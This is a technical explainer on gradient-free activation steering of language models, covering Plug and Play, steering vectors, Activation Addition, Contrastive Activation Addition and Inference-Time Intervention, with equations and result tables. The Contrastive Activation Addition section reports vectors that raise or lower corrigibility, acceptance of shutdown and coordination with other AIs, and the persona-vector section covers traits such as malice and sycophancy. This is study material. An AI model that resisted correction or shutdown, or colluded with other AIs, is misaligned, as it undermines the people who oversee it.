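# Gradient-free steering of language models with mean shifts and transport maps

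## Hidden states, attributes and steering by gradients at every token

Steering a language model means changing the numbers it computes internally while it writes, so that the text has more or less of some attribute, such as toxicity, formality or a focus on physics. Steering leaves the model's weights unchanged, unlike fine-tuning, which trains the model further. It also leaves the prompt unchanged, unlike prompting, where the user asks for the attribute in words. An early method from 2019 uses gradients to recalculate the change for every token. A later family of methods calculates the change once, from two sets of example texts, and reuses it for everything the model writes.

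### From a prompt to the next token

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and the probability of a whole text is the product of these:

$$p(x_0,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i} p(x_i \mid x_0,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

To write, software draws one token from the distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

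Most large language models today are transformers. A transformer first looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token of the prompt, then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from the vector at a position and adds it to that vector, so the vector at any depth is the original token vector plus the updates from all the layers below. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. A hidden state is the vector for one token position at one layer. Many papers call it an "activation" or "representation" instead.

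Positions exchange information through attention. At each layer, the model computes three vectors from each position's hidden state: a query, a key and a value. It compares the current position's query with the keys of the positions before it and takes a weighted average of their values, giving the most weight to those whose keys best match the query. Keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as the text grows, so software stores them instead of recomputing them. When the model predicts the next token, it can access the earlier text only through these stored keys and values.

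After the last layer, one matrix multiplication turns the hidden state at the final position into a score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the scores to probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of the results. The prompt affects the next token only through the hidden states, so changing them changes these probabilities.

### Why an attribute might be a direction

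A hidden state has hundreds or thousands of unlabeled entries, so it isn't obvious which change to them would make a text more positive. The usual working assumption is that each attribute corresponds to a direction. Moving a hidden state along that direction should give the text more of the attribute, and moving it the opposite way should give it less.

Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trace the idea's prominence to a finding of 2013 about word vectors. The vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman", so a single gender vector should carry any masculine word to its feminine counterpart. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) contains a general form of the claim, in which a hidden state is a sum with one vector for each concept it encodes:

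$$h=\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i$$

If that were exactly right, adding more of one $c_i$ would strengthen its concept and leave the other terms unchanged. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes this assumption, the linear representation hypothesis, as the basis for steering with fixed vectors.

*I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) cites linear probes as evidence, in addition to differences between word pairs. A linear probe is a small classifier that predicts an attribute from a weighted sum of a hidden state's entries. If it succeeds, the attribute is readable along one direction. The survey by Lee and colleagues gives an example from a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Probes for black versus white stones reached only 62 to 75 percent accuracy, while probes for "my stone" versus "your stone" reached 99 percent at the fourth of seven layers.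 The hidden states therefore had a direction for whose stone it was, although a human observer would have looked for colour first.

A probe shows that information is present, but showing that the model's output depends on that information requires an intervention. The same survey reports that researchers at Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, and that raising the feature's activation steered the model's answers toward the bridge.

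Theory offers a partial reason to expect all this. The final scores are products of the last hidden state with one vector per token, and mathematical analyses show that this form, together with the usual training objective, favours linear structure. But the proofs cover only the last layer, and steering often works in the middle of the network, where the evidence is experimental. Lee and colleagues report that, for sentiment and detoxification, probing accuracy and steering effects both peak in the middle layers and decline toward the end. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats the hypothesis as a family of versions. The strongest version, that every attribute is a direction, has known counterexamples, but steering requires only the weak version, that the attribute in question is close enough to a direction for shifting the hidden state along it to work.

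### Plug and Play Language Models

Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, did not look for a fixed direction at all. They let a gradient find a new one at every token. Their starting point is Bayes' rule,

$$p(x\mid a)\propto p(a\mid x)\,p(x),$$

where $x$ is the text and $a$ the attribute. An existing language model supplies $p(x)$, here the version of OpenAI's GPT-2 with 345 million parameters. A much smaller attribute model supplies $p(a\mid x)$, the probability that a text has the attribute.

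They used two kinds of attribute model. For topics, it is a list of words. The science list includes "atom", "laboratory" and "hypothesis", and the score is the logarithm of the total probability that the language model assigns to the listed words as the next token. For sentiment, it is a single-layer classifier whose input is the average of the language model's final hidden states over the text. The classifier has about a thousand parameters per attribute.

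Each generation step begins with an ordinary forward pass, in which the model takes the latest token and the stored history $H_t$ of keys and values and produces a next-token distribution. The attribute model then scores the result. Scoring with a word list requires only the distribution, but the sentiment classifier also needs the next token as input. A randomly drawn token would block the gradient, so the software instead feeds in an average of token vectors weighted by the tokens' probabilities.

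Then comes the backward pass. It runs through the language model in reverse and yields the gradient of the score, that is, for every number in the stored history, how much a small increase would raise the score. The weights do not move. Only a correction $\Delta H_t$, which starts at zero, changes:

$$\Delta H_t \leftarrow \Delta H_t + \alpha\,\frac{\nabla \log p(a\mid H_t+\Delta H_t)}{\lVert \nabla \log p(a\mid H_t+\Delta H_t)\rVert^{\gamma}}$$

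The steering strength $\alpha$ scales the step. The denominator reduces the effect of the gradient's size; with $\gamma=1$, the setting for sentiment, the step has the same length whatever the size of the gradient. Scoring, backward pass and update are repeated three times per token for topics and ten times for sentiment. A final forward pass with the updated history gives the steered distribution $\tilde p_{t+1}$. Dathathri and colleagues describe the effect as a gradual reinterpretation of the past, in which the earlier tokens stay the same while the keys and values that represent them change.

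Left alone, this procedure soon produces nonsense that satisfies the attribute model, much as image classifiers can give confident labels to meaningless patterns. Two devices hold it back. The first is a penalty inside the update on the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the steered and unsteered next-token distributions, a quantity that is zero when the two agree and grows as they part. Its weight is small, 0.01 in all the main experiments. The second device acts after the update, and mixes the two distributions before the token is drawn:

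$$x_{t+1}\sim \tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\tilde p_{t+1}^{\,\gamma_{gm}}\;p_{t+1}^{\,1-\gamma_{gm}}$$

Here $\beta$ rescales the result to sum to one, and $\gamma_{gm}$ lies between 0.8 and 0.95. Because the mixture is a product, a token with a very low unsteered probability loses much of its gain from steering. In an invented example with $\gamma_{gm}=0.9$, a token with a steered probability of 0.20 and an unsteered probability of 0.001 ends up at about 0.12 before rescaling. If its unsteered probability were 0.000001, it would end up at about 0.06.

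### What the method achieved in 2019

Human annotators judged whether the texts had the intended topic or sentiment and rated fluency, meaning how natural and well formed the text reads, from 1 to 5. Dathathri and colleagues also measured perplexity, the exponential of a language model's average negative log-probability per token:

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i\mid x_{<i})\Big)$$

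A perplexity of 40 means that the scoring model's average uncertainty about each token equals that of a uniform choice among 40 tokens. Low values mean predictable text. The scoring model here was GPT, the predecessor of GPT-2, so that the generator did not score its own text.

The experiment separates the effect of the gradient updates from that of a method that needs less compute, which is to generate ten texts and keep those that the attribute model scores highest.

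| Variant | Topic: on target | Topic: fluency | Topic: perplexity | Sentiment: on target | Sentiment: fluency | Sentiment: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GPT-2 | 11.1% | 3.60 | 39.9 | 19.3% | 3.54 | 42.1 |
| Selection only | 15.8% | 3.68 | 38.4 | 41.5% | 3.65 | 44.6 |
| Updates only | 46.9% | 3.39 | 43.6 | 39.6% | 2.79 | 41.8 |
| Updates and selection | 51.7% | 3.52 | 44.0 | 73.7% | 3.29 | 46.6 |

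For topics, the effect comes mainly from the gradient. Selection alone barely helps because plain GPT-2 seldom produces text on the topic to select. For sentiment, picking the best of ten unsteered texts was about as effective as steering alone and did not reduce fluency, while steering alone lowered the fluency rating by three quarters of a point. Reaching the headline figure of 73.7 percent requires both steering and selection.

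Perplexity, the automatic measure, does not detect this loss of fluency from sentiment steering. Steered text scores slightly better than plain text (41.8 against 42.1). The individual perplexities also vary widely, with a standard deviation of more than 30.

One comparison favors changing the history over changing the output. Annotators judged 35.7 percent of texts to be on topic with weighted decoding, which multiplies up the probabilities of listed words, and 47.8 percent with updates and selection. Dathathri and colleagues attribute the gap to related words that are not on the list. In one science sample, the steered model wrote "question" and "philosophers" before its first listed word, "laws". Weighted decoding cannot promote such related words because it raises the probabilities of listed words only.

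The same method can steer text away from an attribute such as toxicity, by following a classifier's gradient in the direction that lowers its toxicity score. On prompts that an attacker had optimised to make GPT-2 produce racist text, the share of toxic outputs fell from 63.6 to 4.6 percent. On three ordinary prompts, each the name of an ethnic or religious group, the share fell from 10 to 6 percent on one and from 12 to 4 percent on another, but rose from 8 to 10 percent on the third.

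High steering strength makes the text unreadable. With the opening words "The potato" and the topic science, samples stayed readable up to $\alpha=0.04$, four times the usual setting for topics. At 0.05 the model began repeating the word "experiment", and at 0.1 it produced little else. The attribute model does not penalize this repetition, because "experiment" is on its word list. Stopping the updates after the first 20 tokens reduced the problem.

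### From a loop at every token to a change computed once

The loop slows generation because, with ten updates, each new token takes roughly ten forward and ten backward passes before the model can write it. *GeDi* (2020) reports 0.060 seconds per token for plain generation on the larger GPT2-XL and 3.116 seconds for Plug and Play, about 52 times as long. At those speeds, a passage of 256 tokens takes over 13 minutes instead of 15 seconds. The figures come from a paper proposing a competing method, but the number of passes makes a slowdown of that order unsurprising.

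In their human ratings of book-chapter continuations, annotators gave plain GPT2-XL an average of 3.18 on a five-point scale of positivity. Plug and Play raised this to 3.53 when steering up and lowered it to 2.62 when steering down, and the text remained about as book-like as before. The shift is real but moderate, given that generation takes fifty times as long.

Computing the change to the hidden states before generation starts removes almost all of the slowdown. In the simplest case, the change is one vector, the difference between the mean hidden states of two sets of texts, and applying it takes one addition per token and layer. An attribute model, if one is used at all, is needed only before generation, and the software no longer has to store the intermediate results that a backward pass requires.

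Replacing the gradient with a fixed vector removes any response to the text being written. The gradient depends on the words so far, and its size can be informative. When steering toward topics, Dathathri and colleagues scaled their updates so that the push was weaker where a listed word would hardly fit. A fixed vector pushes equally hard in the middle of a proper name and at the start of a sentence, and it keeps pushing after the text is as positive as intended. The replacement also removes the divergence penalty, which restrained how far each push moved the next-token distribution.

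*Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas, 2026) describes a method that first lets the model draft a whole response. The method then re-encodes the model's attention queries as sparse features (longer vectors with few active entries) and moves these by gradient ascent toward the average for the desired attribute. This took roughly 107 to 422 steps on a path-planning task. On TruthfulQA, which tests truthful answering, a variant without the sparse encoding scored 0.741 with a small Qwen model, compared with 0.708 for the best of three fixed-vector methods. The variant also changed the next-token distribution less than any of the three.

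A steering method is gradient-free if it needs no backward pass through the model during generation. Gradients may still be used beforehand to fit the steering vector or map. A developer may train a probe by gradient descent and use its weights as the vector, or, as in some of the earlier work that Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas review, optimise a vector or a whole map through the language model itself. A difference of means needs no gradients for fitting either. *GeDi* also generates without gradients, at 0.095 seconds per token, but it reweights the output probabilities with a second language model that runs alongside the first, and does not change the hidden states.

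## Adding one fixed vector computed from two sets of examples

The simplest gradient-free method needs two sets of texts and a little arithmetic. The target set has the attribute, for instance a few hundred friendly restaurant reviews. The source set lacks it or has its opposite. The procedure has five steps:

1. Collect the two sets, keeping them as alike as possible in everything except the attribute.
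2. Run the model on every text and record the hidden state at one layer, either at a chosen token position or averaged over several.
3. Average the hidden states of each set, which gives the means $\mu_T$ (target) and $\mu_S$ (source).
4. Subtract the source mean from the target mean.
5. During generation, add the result, multiplied by the steering strength $\alpha$, to the hidden states at that layer, and let the remaining layers run as usual.

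In symbols,

$$v=\mu_T-\mu_S,\qquad h' = h+\alpha v.$$

Suppose hidden states had only two entries. The target texts give (3,1) and (5,1), with mean (4,1), and the source texts give (1,0) and (1,2), with mean (1,1). The difference of means is (3,0). Steering at a strength of 0.5 adds half of this difference, which moves the state (1,2) to (2.5,2). At a strength of 1, the two source states move to (4,0) and (4,2). Their mean equals the target mean, but they still vary along the second coordinate, while the target states vary along the first. As a transport map, the difference of means therefore corrects only the average. A negative strength pushes text away from the attribute.

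The recipe doesn't specify the texts, the layer, the token positions or the size of $\alpha$, and the best-known early methods differ mainly in these choices. Researchers tested these methods on models from 2019 to 2024, all far weaker than current ones, so the numbers below are historical.

### Vectors that reproduce a single sentence

The term "steering vector" comes from work that began with single sentences. Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, asked whether one vector could make GPT-2 write a given sentence word for word. They took the smallest GPT-2, with 117 million parameters and 12 layers, and kept its weights fixed. Starting from a random vector $z$, they used gradient descent to raise the probability of the sentence $x$:

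$$\hat z=\arg\max_{z}\sum_{t}\log p(x_t\mid x_{<t},z)$$

To get the sentence back, they gave the model a start token, added $\hat z$ to a hidden state and always took the most probable next token. Subramani (2026) recalls in *Harnessing the Latent Space* that a vector originally counted as a steering vector for a sentence only if the model then reproduced that sentence exactly. He and his co-authors had already done this in 2019 with LSTMs, an older kind of recurrent network, but the optimisation was very slow.

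With GPT-2, it worked almost perfectly if Subramani and colleagues added the vector in the middle of the network. They tested it on sentences from films, books, news and Wikipedia, and scored the results with BLEU, which measures overlap of word sequences from 0 to 100. Adding the vector at layer 6 or 7 gave scores between 99 and 100, even when they added it only at the first token position. Adding it to the token embeddings gave 34, and adding it just before the output gave 7.

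Subramani and colleagues next built a vector for sentiment. They optimised one vector for each of 100 positive and 100 negative sentences from Yelp reviews, averaged each group and subtracted one average from the other. To change the sentiment of a new sentence, they optimised a vector for it and added the difference, multiplied by a chosen strength. "The desserts were very bland" came back unchanged at strengths of 0.5 and 1, but at 1.5 the model wrote that they were very tasty. In the other direction, "the taste is excellent!" became a loop about bitter taste at 1.5 and "the taste is unpleasant" at 2. Such repetition was common at high strengths. Overall, the results were about as good as those of autoencoders that other researchers had trained specially for the task, and ten sentences per class were enough to be competitive.

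This procedure required gradient descent to find a vector for every example and for every sentence to be changed. Later methods avoid gradient descent by subtracting hidden states that the model computes anyway when it processes a text, and they steer whatever the model generates without needing a vector for each sentence. Subramani describes the 2022 procedure as difference-of-means steering and notes the later shift from optimised vectors to ordinary hidden states.

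### Activation Addition: one pair of prompts

In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) reduce each set to a single short text, typically a pair such as "Love" and "Hate". They pad the shorter text with spaces until both have the same number of tokens, run the model on each, and subtract the hidden states position by position to get one vector per token. They then add these vectors, multiplied by $\alpha$, to the hidden states at the start of the user's prompt and add nothing at later positions. This affects the text that follows only through attention, by changing the keys and values computed from the first few positions.

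Both prompts in the pair matter. When Turner and colleagues added only the hidden states for "Love", GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) continued "I hate you because" with insults. When they also subtracted the hidden states for "Hate", it continued "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". The hidden state for "Love" presumably encodes much besides affection, such as being a single capitalised word at the start of a text, and the hidden state for "Hate" encodes most of the same things.

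Their most careful test used a wedding vector, "weddings" minus a space, added at layer 16 of 48 with a strength of 1. They sampled 300,000 web documents, half of which contained words such as "bride" or "married", and compared the perplexity of the steered and unsteered models on each sentence. Steering multiplied perplexity by 0.875 on wedding-related sentences, meaning the model predicted them better, and by 0.994 on unrelated sentences. Writing "weddings" in front of each sentence instead gave factors of 0.890 and 1.132. The vector therefore improved predictions on wedding-related sentences about as much as the prompt did, without making predictions worse on unrelated ones.

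In a second experiment, the researchers added the vector at different layers. For each layer, they generated 200 continuations of "I went up to my friend and said" and counted those with a wedding word. The share was about 2 percent without steering. With steering, it peaked at over 90 percent at layer 6 of 48 and then declined, although Turner and colleagues recommend middle layers in general.

Adding such a vector appears to do more than insert a word into the prompt. The vector computed from the pair "Anger" and "Calm" makes GPT-2-XL abusive when added at layer 20. When only the difference between the two token embeddings was added at that layer, the continuations stayed roughly as mild as without steering. Most of the vector's effect must therefore come from what the layers below 20 compute from the word.

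A later version of the paper adds results for OPT with 6.7 billion parameters and Llama 3 with 8 billion, both steered with the vector for love minus hate. In the toxicity test, the models continued 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of web sentence openings, and an automatic classifier scored the continuations for toxicity. In the sentiment test, they continued 1,000 film reviews, and the goal was to reverse the reviewer's opinion. The paper measures perplexity with OpenAI's davinci-002.

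| Task and model | Unsteered | Steered | Perplexity, unsteered | Perplexity, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity score, OPT | 0.134 | 0.112 | 8.9 | 13.8 |
| Toxicity score, Llama 3 | 0.114 | 0.108 | 6.3 | 6.7 |
| Negative to positive, OPT | 44.5% | 56.4% | 9.4 | 21.0 |
| Negative to positive, Llama 3 | 41.7% | 66.9% | 6.1 | 15.2 |
| Positive to negative, OPT | 17.5% | 43.2% | 9.0 | 24.2 |
| Positive to negative, Llama 3 | 13.8% | 26.8% | 5.8 | 8.6 |

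Adding the vector reduces toxicity only slightly, and barely at all on Llama 3. It changes sentiment much more, but the steered text has between one and a half and almost three times the perplexity of the unsteered text. The continuations also become less similar to the reviews they are supposed to continue. When Llama 3 was steered toward positive sentiment, this similarity fell from 0.426 to 0.275.

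Turner and colleagues compare these perplexities favourably with those of competing methods, some of which exceed 50, but the comparison is weak. They copied most of the competitors' figures from papers by researchers who had sampled from the whole next-token distribution. Turner and colleagues' own software sampled only from the most probable tokens, those making up the top 30 percent of the probability, which alone makes text more predictable. The published figures for one competitor also came from a different scoring model. The fairer comparison is between the table's steered and unsteered columns.

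To test whether steering damages a model's knowledge, they had GPT-2-XL complete 29,774 statements of general knowledge with and without the wedding vector. The right answer was among the model's top guesses about equally often either way. This suggests that a mild vector does little damage, but the test used a strength of 1, and Turner, Thiergart and colleagues give 3 to 15 as the typical range in *Activation Addition*, an earlier version of the same paper. A strength of 100 produced broken sentences about weddings, and a pair meant to teach the rule "always follow the word goose with a scream" produced gibberish. Each of the striking sample texts in the paper is the best of three attempts, picked by eye.

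### Contrastive Activation Addition: hundreds of paired answers

A single pair of prompts carries accidents of wording into the vector. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged over 290 to 1,000 pairs instead. Each pair consists of one two-option question followed by two different answers. One question, for example, announces that the developers want the model to use more slang and asks if it consents. Option A is yes and option B is no. The text ending in "A" goes into the target set for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, and the otherwise identical text ending in "B" goes into the source set. The hidden state comes from the position of the answer letter, and the steering vector at layer $l$ is

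$$v_l=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(p,\,c_+,\,c_-)\in D}\big[a_l(p,c_+)-a_l(p,c_-)\big],$$

where $D$ is the set of pairs, $p$ the question, $c_+$ and $c_-$ the two letters and $a_l$ the recorded hidden state. Because every question occurs in both sets, this average of differences equals the difference of the two means.

The hidden state at a single answer letter can represent which answer the model has given, because attention can bring in the text of option A when the model processes "A". Panickssery and colleagues checked this by letting Llama 2 continue writing after the letter. The model usually went on to justify the chosen answer, even one it would not normally give.

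Pairing holds the subject of the question constant, and averaging reduces the other accidental differences between the examples. If these vary independently from pair to pair, their contribution to the average shrinks by the square root of the number of pairs, to about a seventeenth with 290 pairs and a thirty-second with 1,000. Averaging does not reduce differences that recur in every pair. For example, if the desired answer were nearly always A, the vector would also contain whatever distinguishes the letter A from B. The hidden states separate by letter, and they begin to separate by behaviour about a third of the way up the network. For refusal in the 7-billion-parameter model, the separation by behaviour appears suddenly between layers 9 and 10.

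The researchers steered the instruction-tuned chat versions of Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They tried every layer with strengths of 1 and −1 on 50 held-out questions per behaviour. Layer 13 worked best in the smaller model and layer 14 or 15 in the larger. During generation, they added the vector at every position after the user's prompt, including the model's own words. They also rescaled the vectors so that a strength of 1 adds a vector of the same length for every behaviour.

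The next table gives the results at strengths of −1, 0 and 1. The multiple-choice score is the average probability the model assigned to the answer that shows the behaviour. In the open-ended test, GPT-4 rated each of the model's answers from 0 to 10.

| Behaviour | Pairs | Multiple choice, 13B | Open-ended, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 360 | 0.20 / 0.22 / 0.39 | 0.58 / 0.26 / 0.94 |
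| Corrigibility | 290 | 0.45 / 0.57 / 0.83 | 2.30 / 2.82 / 4.70 |
| Hallucination | 1,000 | 0.42 / 0.54 / 0.78 | 2.60 / 3.28 / 3.84 |
| Preference for immediate reward | 950 | 0.44 / 0.49 / 0.66 | 0.20 / 1.65 / 4.38 |
| Acceptance of shutdown | 903 | 0.28 / 0.35 / 0.63 | 4.28 / 4.75 / 5.66 |
| Sycophancy | 1,000 | 0.56 / 0.63 / 0.60 | 0.26 / 0.58 / 1.26 |
| Refusal | 408 | 0.56 / 0.78 / 0.86 | 4.60 / 4.62 / 4.62 |

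(The paper's name for acceptance of shutdown is "Survival Instinct", although its scoring gives high marks to answers that accept being switched off.)

Most behaviours move the intended way, and some move a lot. The main finding is that a vector computed from single letters changes whole paragraphs, which means the vector captures more than the test format. Panickssery and colleagues describe the method as effective for all seven behaviours, but these figures only partly support that. Adding the sycophancy vector slightly lowers sycophancy in the multiple-choice test, and the refusal vector has practically no effect on free answers. For coordination with other AIs, free answers score higher whether the vector is added or subtracted. Larger strengths might help, and the sample answers in the paper use 2 and −2.

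An instruction in the system prompt, the text that sets a chat model's general behaviour, did about as well as the vector at this strength. For corrigibility, the instruction alone raised the multiple-choice score from 0.57 to 0.79, the vector alone to 0.83, and both together to 0.93. For immediate reward, the score was 0.81 with the instruction, 0.66 with the vector, and 0.94 with both.

The paper checks steering's effect on the model's other abilities mainly with MMLU, a test of school and professional knowledge in 57 subjects, cut down to ten questions per subject and two answer options. The unsteered 13B model gave the correct option an average probability of 0.63. With vectors added or subtracted, the average ranged from 0.57 to 0.65, which the paper treats as no significant effect. But guessing would score 0.50, so the unsteered model is only 0.13 above chance. Subtracting the hallucination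 vector, the worst case, lowers the average to 0.57 and removes nearly half of that margin.

As a second check, Panickssery and colleagues tested the sycophancy vector on TruthfulQA, a truthfulness benchmark. Subtracting the vector in the 13B model raised its score by 0.02, and adding it lowered the score by 0.03. These shifts are small, but they are in the direction one would expect if flattery and falsehood are related. Both GPT-4's ratings and human readers found that text quality declined at larger strengths, so the researchers limited the range they used. They suspect that adding the vector at every position limits how large the strength can be.

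A vector computed at layer 13 also worked when added at other layers, and it worked better at some earlier ones, though the effect dropped steeply around layer 17. Vectors computed from the base model also steered the chat model, so the further training had not changed these directions much. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) extends the refusal experiment to the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, testing every layer and adding the vector at every token position.

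### Inference-Time Intervention: selected attention heads

Both of these methods change the residual stream. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, made a narrower change, aimed at truthful answers. A transformer layer runs several copies of attention, called heads, in parallel, each with its own queries, keys and values. Each head produces a short vector, which a matrix then maps into the residual stream. LLaMA-7B, the main model in the study, has 1,024 heads, and most of them presumably have little to do with truth.

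To find those that do, Li and colleagues used TruthfulQA, whose 817 questions target common misconceptions. Each question has several true and false answers, for a total of 5,918 question-answer pairs. They ran the model on each pair and recorded every head's output at the last token. For each head, they trained a linear probe on four fifths of the pairs to tell true answers from false ones, then measured its accuracy on the rest. Many probes did no better than chance, while the best, for a head in layer 14, reached 83.3 percent. The method ranks all heads by this accuracy and steers only the top $K$.

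During generation, each selected head gets a constant shift:

$$x_{l+1}=x_l+\sum_{h}W_l^h\big(o_l^h+\alpha\,\sigma_l^h\,\theta_l^h\big)$$

Here $x_l$ is the residual stream at layer $l$, $o_l^h$ is the output of head $h$, and $W_l^h$ is the matrix that maps this output into the residual stream. The vector $\theta_l^h$ is the truthful direction for that head, and $\sigma_l^h$ is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along it. The shift is zero for heads outside the top $K$. Scaling by $\sigma_l^h$ moves each of the top $K$ heads by the same number of standard deviations, whether its outputs are large or small. The software applies the same shift for every new token, so a developer can also store it in the model as a bias term, a constant that the layer adds anyway. Steering then adds almost no computation time.

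After a sweep on a small part of the data, Li and colleagues chose 48 heads and a strength of 15 standard deviations. This shift is less drastic than it sounds because each head contributes only a small part of the residual stream. Shifting heads by 20 standard deviations in random directions left the model almost unchanged. The other two methods measure strength in different units, so a 15 here can't be compared directly with a 15 in Activation Addition.

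#### Probe direction or difference of means

The probes' weights are a second candidate for $\theta$. Li and colleagues compared this direction with the difference of means, a random direction, and a direction from Contrast-Consistent Search, a method that finds truth-like directions without labels. They tuned the steering strength separately for each direction. The main score multiplies the rate of true answers by the rate of informative ones, so a model can't score well by always replying "I have no comment". The last column gives the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much steering changed next-token predictions on ordinary web text.

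| Direction | Best strength | True × informative | True | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30.5% | 31.6% | 0 |
| Random | 20 | 31.2% | 32.3% | 0.02 |
| Contrast-Consistent Search | 5 | 33.4% | 34.7% | 0.06 |
| Probe weights | 15 | 34.8% | 36.3% | 0.06 |
| Difference of means | 20 | 42.3% | 45.1% | 0.27 |

The difference of means improves the main score almost three times as much as the probe direction, even with the steering strength tuned separately for the probe. Li and colleagues used the difference of means in all their other experiments. However, it disturbs ordinary predictions more, and its score varied by about five percentage points from run to run, compared with one for the probe.

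Why should the best direction for recognising true answers be a poor one for producing them? A probe may use entries that don't differ between the sets at all, if they help to cancel noise. Take two classes of hidden states whose means differ by (3,0), as in the small example above, and suppose that within each class the two entries tend to rise and fall together. If the first entry has variance 2, the second variance 1 and their covariance is 1, the best linear classifier has weights proportional to

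$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}3\\0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}3\\-3\end{pmatrix}.$$

The classifier subtracts the second entry because that entry reveals some of the noise in the first. This makes sense for reading, but in steering it pushes the second entry down, even though true and false texts have the same average there. Li and colleagues draw the same situation in their appendix and conclude that the direction most correlated with truth may not be the one that causes truthful text.

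#### Results and side effects

When Li and colleagues gave each method only 5 percent of the questions as examples, steering raised LLaMA-7B's combined score from 30.5 to 43.5 percent. Fine-tuning on the same examples gave 36.1 percent. Putting examples into the prompt gave 49.5 percent, and combining this with steering gave 51.4 percent. With half of the questions used for fitting and the other half for testing, steering raised the combined score of Alpaca, an instruction-tuned LLaMA, from 32.5 to 65.1 percent, and that of Vicuna, another such model, from 51.5 to 74.0 percent.

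A shift toward truthfulness can correct some false answers, but it can't supply facts that the model lacks. On 22 questions about superstitions, steering changed eight answers from false to true and none from true to false. For example, the answer to what happens if you smash a mirror changed from seven years of bad luck to the pieces breaking. On weather and related facts, ten of 17 answers were wrong both with and without steering.

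Steering can also make the model evasive. The prompt in these experiments included an instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless certain, and the model gave this reply more often as steering strength increased. The combined score therefore first rises with strength, then falls.

Predictions on ordinary web text also got worse. Li and colleagues report this as cross-entropy, the logarithm of perplexity. For LLaMA-7B, in the experiment with 5 percent of the questions, cross-entropy rose from 2.16 to 2.48, which corresponds to a rise in perplexity from about 9 to 12. For Vicuna it rose from 2.63 to 3.36, so perplexity doubled from about 14 to 29. Li and colleagues call these increases relatively low, which is hard to accept for Vicuna, the model that also shows one of the largest gains in truthfulness.

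Results were better on three tests of factual knowledge. With the directions and settings from TruthfulQA, LLaMA-7B improved from 46.6 to 51.3 percent on Natural Questions, from 89.6 to 91.1 on TriviaQA and from 35.7 to 40.2 on MMLU. The model chose among given answers in all three tests, so they would not reveal a loss of fluency in its own writing.

Restricting the change to a few heads helped. When Li and colleagues shifted all heads, the best strength was only 5 and the combined score was 35.4 percent, compared with 42.3 percent for selected heads.

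### When an attribute has no opposite

Some concepts have an obvious opposite to subtract, such as hate for love or false for true, but the choice is less clear for fairy tales or texts about physics. Mean-centring doesn't need an opposite. *A Causal Explainable Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2024) summarises the method as subtracting the average hidden state over all training texts from the average over the target set, so the source set is text in general.

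Subtracting the source mean is necessary because hidden states are not centred on zero. In the small example, the target mean is (4,1) and the source mean is (1,1). Steering with the target mean alone would also raise the second entry, whose mean is the same in both sets, and any steering strength large enough to have an effect would push every hidden state along that shared component. Steering with "Love" without subtracting "Hate" seems to fail for the same reason.

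It does little harm if the general texts include some with the attribute. Suppose that a share $\pi$ of them has it, with the same mean as the target set, and that the rest have mean $\mu_R$. Then

$$\mu_T-\big(\pi\mu_T+(1-\pi)\mu_R\big)=(1-\pi)(\mu_T-\mu_R).$$

If a tenth of the general texts are fairy tales, the vector points the same way but is a tenth shorter, which a larger strength makes up for. The method's weakness is that the vector also includes everything else that sets the target texts apart. If all the fairy tales are nineteenth-century translations, the vector will also contain old-fashioned English, because no paired source text cancels it.

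But writing good pairs by hand for each new attribute is slow. *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) automates the work for character traits such as malice, sycophancy and the tendency to invent facts. A user supplies a trait's name and a short description, and a strong language model writes pairs of system prompts, one for the trait and one for its opposite, along with questions likely to bring the trait out and instructions for a judge model. The model to be steered answers the same questions under both prompts. The judge scores the answers, and the procedure discards those that don't match their prompt, such as a harmless reply to an instruction to be malicious. The persona vector is the difference between the mean hidden states of the two remaining groups, averaged over all tokens of each answer.

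Contrastive Activation Addition takes hidden states from a single answer letter in text the model didn't write. Persona vectors use whole answers the model generated, which are closer to the text the vector will later steer. Both groups of answers respond to the same questions, so the topic largely cancels here too. But if malicious answers also tend to be shorter or more theatrical than kind ones, the vector will include those differences.

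## Matching means and covariances with an affine map

Adding a difference of means gives the source states the target mean but leaves their spread unchanged. If toxic and harmless texts also differ in how widely their hidden states scatter, or in which entries rise and fall together, a fixed vector can't correct that. An affine map can correct it because it multiplies the hidden state by a matrix before adding a vector, so different states move by different amounts. The theory of optimal transport gives a formula for the matrix.

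### Optimal transport

An optimal transport problem has a source distribution, a target distribution and a cost for moving mass from one point to another. A transport map assigns each source point a destination so that the moved mass takes on the shape of the target. The optimal map does this at the lowest total cost. Work on steering normally uses squared distance as the cost:

$$\min_{T}\ \mathbb{E}\,\lVert T(h)-h\rVert^2\quad\text{such that } T(h)\text{ has the target distribution.}$$

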